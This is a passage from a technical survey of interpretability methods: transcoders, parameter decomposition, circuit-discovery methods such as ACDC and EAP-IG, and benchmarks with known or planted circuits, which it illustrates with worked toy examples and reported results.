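An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produces them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains *transcoders*, which imitate the computation of a feedforward layer. A transcoder takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output as a sparse sum of directions. According to the paper's abstract, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

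Each latent in a transcoder reads one direction from the input and writes another to the output, much as each unit does in the feedforward layer the transcoder imitates. Researchers can therefore compare the latents with the network's units as well as with latents from another run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made both comparisons for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model. They treated each unit's positive and negative activations as separate features, for a total of 20,480. They trained TopK transcoders of several sizes, using two seeds for each, and required a cosine above 0.7 for both reading and writing directions.

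| Latents in the transcoder | Recur with another seed | Match a unit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The share of recurring latents that also match a unit is 78% in the smallest transcoder and 48% in the largest. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger slightly more than doubles the number of recurring latents, so most of the additional latents are specific to one run.

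The latents that match units also account for most of the similarity between the transcoder's computation and the layer's. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the *Jacobian*, the table of how small changes in each input affect each output. The Jacobian of a public transcoder for the same layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's Jacobian. The similarity was about the same using only the latents that match units, and about 0.05 using only the others. This test does not cover the effects of larger interventions.

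Many of the remaining latents had also changed little during training. In a TopK transcoder, the median cosine between these latents' encoder weights and their random starting values was 0.48, compared with almost zero for latents that matched units. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore be randomness left over from initialization, rather than a choice between equally good axes. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents moved far from their starting values whether or not they matched a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many JumpReLU latents that recurred without matching units, so the close link between recurrence and units may be specific to TopK.

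The units also lack some of what a transcoder finds. The researchers chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for a latent or unit that detected each one. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase, but this almost never happened with units. It is unclear whether Gemma represents these phrases as separate features or the transcoder learned them from regularities in the text. Units may also be less useful in early layers, where few transcoder latents match them.

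### Decomposing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides up the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version and tested it on three toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method that is cheaper to run and less sensitive to its settings. The newer method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

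W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

Each part, called a *subcomponent*, reads direction v_c from the incoming activations and writes direction u_c to the output. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, then penalises any change in the model's output. Another penalty keeps the importance values low.

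Unimportant subcomponents must therefore be removable in any combination, not just all at once. If two subcomponents have effects that cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important. An SAE's reconstruction error includes no such test.

At least one study has applied both parameter decomposition and an activation-based method to the same model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They decomposed its weights with *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), a new version of the method that also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. They compared the result with ordinary transcoders and with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents can write to several layers.

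VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 at each position in the text. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, while the decomposed model's loss was between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers removed the unimportant subcomponents. But a longer search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changed the output.

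Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers at once with each method's version. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted active parts per weight matrix, per layer, or by the number of active parameters.

The comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained to preserve the model's output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer's output. With matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it did better when the test differed from the training objective. VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace one broader feature.

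These scores measure how well each decomposition works, not whether the methods found the same parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be treated as a form of parameter decomposition, with each latent's encoder weights as v_c, its decoder direction as u_c, and its importance set to 1 whenever it is active. So a more direct test could match the reading directions of VPD's subcomponents with the transcoder's encoder weights, and their writing directions with its decoder directions. Low overlap would still need careful interpretation, since the same computation might be divided along different axes, as in the Hadamard example.

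## Circuits: whether discovery methods select the same connections

Dictionaries are hard to compare partly because each training run produces its own list of parts. Circuit discovery mostly avoids this problem because researchers usually take the parts, such as attention heads and feedforward layers, from the model's design. Two methods applied to the same model therefore select from the same list, but they often select different parts.

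### How the methods choose connections

The methods compared here use pairs of inputs. A *clean* input produces the behaviour, and a *corrupted* input is similar but lacks whatever triggers it. For example, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted version has a starting year ending in 01, so it doesn't favour any particular ending. To remove a connection, researchers replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted input.

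Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced *automatic circuit discovery* (ACDC). ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. Each test uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the output probabilities with the full model's. If removing a connection raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves it out permanently, so each test depends on what has already been removed. In the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

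Testing every connection separately is slow. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when a connection's value changes slightly:

score = (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean input.

EAP with *integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) replaces the gradient at the clean input with the average gradient along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. With both methods, researchers rank connections by the size of their scores and keep a chosen number of the highest-ranked ones.

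A *learned mask* gives each connection a number m between 0 and 1. The connection carries m times its clean value plus (1 − m) times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the output while keeping as few connections as possible. Researchers then round each number to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier technique, subnetwork probing, to learn masks over heads and feedforward layers. Later methods, such as Edge Pruning, learn a mask over the connections themselves.

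### Two connections that can replace each other

Suppose two connections carry values a and b to an output y = min(1, a + b). Both values are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing both clean values with the corrupted ones lowers y from 1 to 0, but replacing only one has no effect, because min(1, 0 + 1) is still 1.

EAP also misses both connections. On the clean input, a + b is 2, which is above the limit of 1, so a small change in a or b doesn't affect y. Both gradients are therefore 0, which makes both scores 0.

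EAP-IG moves a and b together from 0 to 1. As they increase, y rises until it reaches its limit at a = b = 0.5, then stays flat. The gradient is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which gives each connection a score of 0.5 in absolute value. The two scores add up to the total change in y.

ACDC keeps whichever connection it tests last. If it tests a first, removing a doesn't change y, so ACDC discards a. Removing b then lowers y to 0, so ACDC keeps b. Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting, and the order affected the result in one of their experiments.

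With a learned mask, y = min(1, m_a + m_b). If training minimises (1 − y)² + λ(m_a + m_b), the best total is 1 − λ/2, and every split of that total between the two connections gives the same loss. With λ = 0.1, masks of 0.95 and 0 round to a circuit that works, but two masks of 0.475 both round to 0, which destroys the behaviour. A method that pushes each mask towards 0 or 1 during training is more likely to keep one connection, but which one it keeps depends on incidental details of the training.

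| Method | Result for a | Result for b | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one connection at a time | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | Neither, or an arbitrary choice |
| EAP-IG | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both, or an arbitrary one if there is room for only one |
| ACDC, testing a first | 0 | 1 | b |
| ACDC, testing b first | 1 | 0 | a |
| Learned mask | Any share of the total | The rest | Usually one of the two |

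The methods differ in this noiseless example because the network has two ways to produce the output. A circuit containing only a and a circuit containing only b each reproduce the clean output perfectly.

Patching in the other direction reveals the redundancy. If we start from the corrupted input and restore only the clean value of a, y rises from 0 to 1, and restoring only b does the same. Each connection is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The opposite is true if the output requires both, as in y = max(0, a + b − 1), where removing either connection lowers y to 0 and restoring only one has no effect. Testing in both directions distinguishes the two cases, but ACDC, as described here, tests only removals.

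### ACDC and EAP-IG on the same models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies both methods to five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy a word from earlier in a list. After A B C D … A B C, for example, the model should continue with D. The corrupted input replaces the second A B C with random words. The table compares circuits with equal numbers of connections. Its last column applies the chance formula given earlier to the average ACDC circuit size.

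| Model | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Jaccard overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The overlap is far above chance throughout. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.28 share about 44% of their connections. But in the largest model, one of these circuits has an accuracy of 88% and the other only 2%, so a large overlap doesn't show that two circuits work equally well. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC to recover half of the full model's accuracy.

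One likely reason is that EAP-IG scores connections separately, so the highest-scoring ones may not form a complete route. Suppose a and b each reach y through two connections in a row, and EAP-IG gives all four connections a score of 0.5. If the circuit can include only two connections, only two of the six possible pairs form a complete route. ACDC always ends with a complete route here, because it tests each connection in a network that already lacks the ones it has removed.

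This disagreement is therefore not evidence of two equally good circuits, nor does it show that ACDC is better in general. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on the MIB benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) and that other gradient-based methods remained competitive. This is compatible with EAP-IG's poor performance on the copying task, which occurred mainly when its circuits had to be as small as ACDC's.

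### One task with 75 circuits

The main experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the method and the task fixed and varies how common the words are. The researchers divided words into four frequency bands and added a control condition in which words appear in proportion to their frequency in the training text. They drew three input samples for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on every sample in each of the five models, which produced 75 circuits.

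Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. From these two results alone, one might conclude that models copy rare and common words in different ways.

To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those that appeared in only one and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. In Pythia-410M, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.450 on the band they came from and by 0.434 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.024. Across the five models, connections that looked specific to one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

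A direct intervention gave the same result. The researchers replaced the model's activations at the last word with those from another list, sometimes from a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other list at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. Word frequency did affect when the prediction formed, as the models settled on rare words in later layers than on common ones.

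A method that always found transfer between circuits would produce the same results, so the researchers also built a case with two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models trained to have them.

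For these reasons, the paper attributes the 75 circuits to one copying mechanism in each model. But the redundancy differs from that in the example with a and b, where either connection works alone. When the researchers removed any one of the 75 circuits and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%, so none of the models had a complete second route outside its circuit. In most of the models, the connections that all conditions share include a disproportionate number of the attention heads known to carry out copying, and the interchangeable connections lie outside this shared set.

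The interchangeable connections still matter as a group. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared core alone recovers only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, including every connection that appears in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the gap. Connections found in only one condition tend to rank near or below the cut-off when scored with EAP-IG, which fits the idea that small differences between samples determine which borderline connections ACDC keeps.

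The test could miss a circuit's advantage on its own band if that advantage were below about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for all word positions at once, so it can't detect bands that use the same connection at different positions. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, transfer results were similar, but circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger.

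### What replaces a removed connection

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove everything outside it. Suppose a and b are both 1 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest, so each has a mean of 0.5. If we remove both connections by setting a and b to zero, y falls to 0 on the clean inputs. If we set them to their means instead, y = min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1. An empty circuit then has perfect faithfulness on clean inputs, although y no longer depends on a or b.

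Real models show similar sensitivity. Miller and colleagues (2024), cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that faithfulness scores can depend on the type of ablation and that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs. Conmy and colleagues found that methods were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted input. On two small networks with known circuits, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted values but found the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

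Neither choice is best for every purpose. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from other inputs, partly because zeros and means can put a network in a state that no real input produces. But using values from a corrupted input removes only the information that differs from the clean input, so a connection that carries only shared information will seem unimportant.

The choice of ablation values also affects how we interpret the 75 circuits. With values from corrupted inputs, connections specific to one band helped slightly more on that band than on others. The paper attributes this advantage to the corrupted values, because it disappears with zeros and is not statistically significant with means. This argument is weaker than it seems for the three largest models. With zeros, the added connections improved their accuracy by at most 0.004 on any band, which left almost no effect to compare. With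 means, the advantage in these models was two to four times larger than with corrupted values, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. The evidence that any own-band advantage is small is therefore stronger than the evidence that it comes only from the type of ablation.

Researchers also have to decide which connections a circuit contains. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any node that has at least one selected connection, while stricter ones keep only the selected connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the looser rule raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. The core of Pythia-1.4B has an accuracy of 0.12 under the strict rule, so a study that used only the looser rule would report an incomplete circuit as almost perfect.

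### Relations that a circuit can't contain

ACDC and the two EAP methods all measure effects on the output. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, compares them with a method that measures the effects of units on one another. This method gradually changes the input until a unit switches off, rather than setting the unit's activation to zero directly, so the network is always in a state that some input can produce. If another unit's activation changes significantly along the way, the method draws an arrow from the suppressed unit to that unit. It also tests groups of units together and records the results in a *directed simplicial complex*, a kind of graph that can link more than two units at once.

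Bleher tested this on two small classifiers whose weights were set by hand, so the correct computation was known. Each network takes a point in the plane and identifies its quadrant. In the simpler network, four units in the first hidden layer detect whether x or y is positive or negative. Each of the four units in the second layer combines two of these signals to detect one quadrant.

For points with positive x and y, the active units in the first layer have activations x and y, and the active unit in the second layer, the quadrant unit, has activation x + y. Switching off the x unit moves the point left until x is zero, which also lowers x + y, so the complex contains an arrow from the x unit to the quadrant unit. Switching off the quadrant unit moves the point diagonally towards the origin, which lowers x and y, so the complex also contains arrows from the quadrant unit back to the x and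 y units. These backward arrows show which activations have to change together when the input changes, not signals travelling backwards through the network.

A circuit can contain only connections that exist in the network. In the simpler network, each quadrant's complex has ten arrows. Four follow real connections, two link units in the same layer, and four point backwards. In the other network, where each first-layer unit responds to a mixture of x and y, between a third and a half of the arrows follow real connections.

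Bleher compared these shared candidates with the circuits from ACDC, EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. One version of EAP-IG measures the change in output by KL divergence, and the other by how far the correct quadrant's output exceeds the average of the rest. The other three methods kept the same number of connections as ACDC. Four methods, two networks and four quadrants gave 32 comparisons.

| Method | Quadrants, out of 8, where it kept every arrow that follows a real connection |
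|---|---|
| ACDC | 7 |
| EAP | 4 |
| EAP-IG, output difference | 8 |
| EAP-IG, KL divergence | 7 |

The circuits contained all of these connections in 26 of the 32 comparisons. A random selection of the same size would contain them all with a probability between 0.002 and 0.12, depending on the case. The methods' scores also tended to rank these connections above the others, with an average AUROC of 0.86 and a minimum of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

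Agreement in the other direction was much weaker. Over all 32 comparisons, the circuits contained 105 of the 112 possible matches, but also 103 connections that were missing from the complexes, so only about half of the circuits' connections had a matching arrow. Bleher found that 68 of the 103 extra connections started at units that were inactive on every input in the quadrant. The complexes can't contain arrows from these units, because an inactive unit can't be switched off. The circuit methods can select these connections because the corrupted inputs come from other quadrants, where the units may be active.

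The 32 comparisons are also less varied than they seem. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees maps each quadrant of the simpler network onto the next, so its four quadrants are essentially the same case. Yet EAP kept 100%, 50%, 75% and 75% of the relevant arrows in these quadrants. The differences must come from random sampling of the inputs and incidental details, such as the order of connections.

Testing groups of units can also miss redundancy. The method tests the joint effect of two units on a third only if it has already found arrows between all three. If a network contained a unit y = min(1, a + b), and a and b depended on different inputs, switching off a or b alone would not affect y or the other unit. The complex would contain no arrows between the three, so the method would never test a and b together.

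Bleher compared circuits only for the handmade networks but also built complexes for trained and untrained ones. The trained networks had larger complexes than the handmade ones, but untrained networks sometimes had even larger ones. In one quadrant, a trained network's complex had 220 elements (units, arrows and larger groups), while the complexes of three untrained networks had 370, 419 and 8. The size of a complex is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the structure it shows.

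### Counting every explanation of a small network

ACDC and similar methods return one circuit per run, so they can't show how many others would pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

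They searched for explanations in two ways. The first starts with a circuit and then works out what it computes. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the unit's activations matched the gate's output.

The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", with "A or B" and "both" as intermediate steps. The researchers assigned each step to a group of units. To test an assignment, they set the step to its value from another input, made the corresponding change to the units' activations, and checked whether the network's answer still matched the algorithm's. An assignment passed only if the answers matched in every case.

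| Question | Number found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits reproduce the behaviour? | 85 |
| How many interpretations does one circuit have? | 535.8 on average |
| How many algorithms match the network? | Both of the two tested |
| How many places in the network can these algorithms occupy? | 159 in total |

The circuit-first search produced 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden units. This count excludes gates spread over several units and interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

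Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that don't affect their answers, because Méloux and colleagues did not restrict their count to the smallest circuits. Six such connections, each either included or left out, would give 2⁶ = 64 perfect circuits built around the same computation. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one in their experiments. The algorithm search is also less affected, because it counted an assignment only if no other assignment extended it.

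As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Larger networks have many more possible circuits, so some of this increase would occur even if the proportion of valid ones stayed the same. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm assignment.

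Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected some reduction, since computing more gates leaves a network with less spare capacity.

### Whether one explanation is needed

One pragmatic reply is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network does or helps people control it, even if other explanations would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to the dispute over subspace patching, where each side wanted something different from an explanation.

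How well this reply works depends on the purpose. The circuit containing only a predicts y perfectly on the clean input, but cutting that connection would not stop the behaviour, because b would still produce it. Someone trying to stop the behaviour needs to know that a and b can replace each other, and neither of the smallest circuits shows this. A researcher could test for this by removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Removing only a leaves y at 1, whereas removing any of the 75 copying circuits almost eliminated the behaviour.

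Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. Another option they discuss is testing each explanation in several ways. Either approach could eliminate some candidates, but they don't show that only one would remain.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models work in the same way, without first having to describe how either one works. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Under this definition, circuits that look different could count as versions of the same explanation.

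To estimate this, they create altered versions of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method of solving the task intact. They then check whether a version of model A has representations closer to those of another version of A than to those of a version of B, and repeat the check for B. Each check counts as 1 if the model is at least as close to its own version and 0 otherwise. If s is the sum over n rounds, the score, called *congruity*, is

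1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models are indistinguishable, each check should succeed about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If every version is closest to its own model, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated numbers, and generated 100 versions of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and those that look for repeated numbers, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

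The next comparison used GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that each family uses a consistent circuit, but that the circuits differ between the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their representations similar whether or not they use the same circuit. Some pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected.

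The score can miss a difference in how much the models' representations vary. Suppose all versions of A have nearly identical representations, while the versions of B are scattered widely around them. The checks for A will always succeed, and those for B will always fail, because each version of B is closer to A than to another version of B. The sum is then the same as for indistinguishable models, so congruity is 1. Reporting the two checks separately would reveal the difference.

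The method also needs a circuit before it can create the altered versions. In the example with a and b, a researcher who starts with the circuit containing only a will treat b as safe to change. Setting b to −1 would then lower y to min(1, 1 − 1) = 0, even though a is intact. A researcher who starts with b would change a instead. Judging explanations by equivalence therefore reduces the need to choose one description, but it still depends on circuit discovery. Cross-testing circuits, as in the copying experiments, needs fewer assumptions when the aim is to compare circuits within one model.

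### From toy networks to language models

The exhaustive counts come from networks with only a few units, and nobody can repeat the search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. But these layers had only three units each, so the search was more like one of a small network than one of a large network.

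Multiple circuits for the same task probably aren't limited to toy networks. Mahale found many circuits with low overlap for a single task in GPT-2 small, and the 75 copying circuits come from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. But the copying circuits only approximate the model, and they share a core that the task requires, so they aren't evidence that a large model has thousands of unrelated mechanisms for each behaviour.

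The small networks don't show how the number of explanations changes at larger scales either. The number rose as networks gained units and fell as they learned more tasks, and a language model has far more units and learns far more tasks.

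## Testing maps against known networks and untrained networks

When two methods disagree about an ordinary trained network, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. They can instead run both methods on a system whose workings they already know. If both maps are true of that system, the methods measure different properties. For example, the four hidden units can be grouped correctly either by their activity or by their effects on the output. If a map is false by its own standard, as when a circuit includes a connection that does nothing, the method has produced an error. A researcher can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

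### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) up to the modules that store numbers and do arithmetic. The simulation recorded every transistor while the chip started up three video games. The researchers had all the wiring and all the activity, as someone studying an artificial network does, so missing data can't explain what the methods failed to find.

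| Method | What it found | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", some of which store state or control registers | Parts of the grouping match real functions, but there is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Transistors that only one game needs | They perform simple operations that have nothing to do with a particular game |
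| Relating activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference | None of the five examples is directly related to brightness |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's) | Registers affect the accumulator, but in one game the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | Each affects the other |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

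The removal experiment shows how a correct measurement can lead to a wrong conclusion. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, which would leave 385 that mattered to some games but not others. Donkey Kong won't start without certain transistors, but that doesn't make them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because each game uses many operations at once.

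Granger causality missed a real influence. The wiring analysis and the six patterns did better, and Jonas and Kording judge them inadequate mainly because the standard was demanding. They wanted a description of how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, and no method came close to providing one.

Like an artificial network, the chip has many simple, deterministic parts that researchers can observe and remove at will. But engineers designed it in modules, and each transistor has only three terminals, whereas a unit in a network may have thousands of inputs. The study also describes its use of the methods as naive and doesn't include activation patching or SAEs. It therefore warns against certain inferences but doesn't measure how often current interpretability methods fail.

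### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can make a test network more like a language model by building a transformer that runs a known program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. One program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. A feedforward layer marks each position with 1 for "x" and 0 for anything else, and an attention head then averages the marks so far. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

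The compiler gives every variable its own part of the residual stream. In this example, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks, and one holds the answer. Anyone testing a method therefore knows which components matter, what they compute and where they write the result.

This neatness also makes compiled transformers unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. A compressed version of a program that sorts numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed network apparently encoded the position as a single number, so the original program no longer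 described exactly how the network sorted.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on compiled transformers and against circuits that researchers had found by hand. Their comparisons didn't show a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

A method that uses only the weights can also do well on these networks. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the RASP program from the compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, which is a weaker standard than finding the same steps. The model was trained on other networks made by the same compiler, so it could rely on regularities that ordinary training doesn't produce.

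Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar". Failing them is evidence against a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a trained network.

### Networks trained to contain a planted circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, combined a known circuit with ordinary gradient descent. They assigned each part of the circuit to an attention head or feedforward layer in a new transformer, then trained the transformer with three penalties:

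- The first penalises wrong answers.
- The second applies when an assigned component receives its activation from another input. The transformer's output must then match what the circuit would produce after the same swap.
- The third applies when a component outside the circuit receives its activation from another input. The output must stay correct for the original input.

The third penalty was new. Without it, a network can pass the first two tests while unassigned components also help compute its output, and Gupta and colleagues found that this happened in practice.

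The benchmark contains 86 of these transformers. 85 have circuits from RASP programs, and one has a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The researchers tested five discovery methods on 16 of the transformers and scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG |
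| EAP-IG | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Learned mask over connections | Worse than ACDC, with no significant difference from EAP-IG |
| Learned mask over components (subnetwork probing) | Clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| EAP | Poor |

The paper concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on only 16 networks could easily miss a moderate difference. The result also doesn't conflict with ACDC's lead on the copying task in Pythia, because AUROC covers circuits of every size.

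The way the circuits were planted may have caused some of the failures. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these transformers were very small, possibly because training had continued until the transformers passed every swap test. Small gradients would hurt EAP and the learned masks more than ACDC, which measures the effect of each removal directly. The gradient methods might not be at the same disadvantage on an ordinary network.

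In other respects, the planted networks are more realistic than the compiled ones. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary transformers. Their accuracy also changed more like that of ordinary transformers when the researchers removed everything ACDC had rejected. But these networks are very small, and each performs only one task. They have too few features for a useful test of SAEs.

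Even in these networks, which components appear to matter depends on the intervention. Components outside the planted circuit had almost no effect when the researchers swapped their activations or replaced them with means. But in one network, setting a component to zero changed the output 75% of the time for the median component outside the circuit and 93% for the median component inside it. This may mean that the planted circuit is incomplete, or that zeros put the network in an abnormal state. The third penalty makes outside components irrelevant to differences between inputs, but they can still contribute a constant that the rest of the network needs. A method that ablates with zeros could therefore find a real dependence and have it counted as an error.

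Circuits that people have found by hand are a less certain standard for testing a method. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the accepted circuit for indirect object identification affected the output more than some components inside it. If a method's results differ from that circuit, the error may be in the circuit.

### Known features for sparse autoencoders

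Researchers can test SAEs without a network by generating activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents, then counted how many features each one recovered.

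When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types (JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits active latents per batch instead of per input, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

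This reverses the order in the stability tests on GPT-2, where TopK latents varied more between seeds than JumpReLU latents. The two results don't contradict each other because the data are different, but the more consistent method may not be the more accurate one. The artificial features may also be simpler than real ones. They occur independently and point in random directions, whereas a language model's features probably have correlated occurrences and related directions.

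### What untrained controls reveal

Researchers can check whether a method finds existing structure by applying it to a network whose structure is already known. They can also apply it to an untrained network to measure how much structure it finds that training could not have produced. In two examples from earlier sections, the clustering of units and the complexes of handcrafted classifiers, untrained networks sometimes produced as much apparent structure as trained ones.

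Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per input on 100 million tokens of text. For each model, they compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
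- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept (the vectors that represent words at the input and output)
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with random noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time

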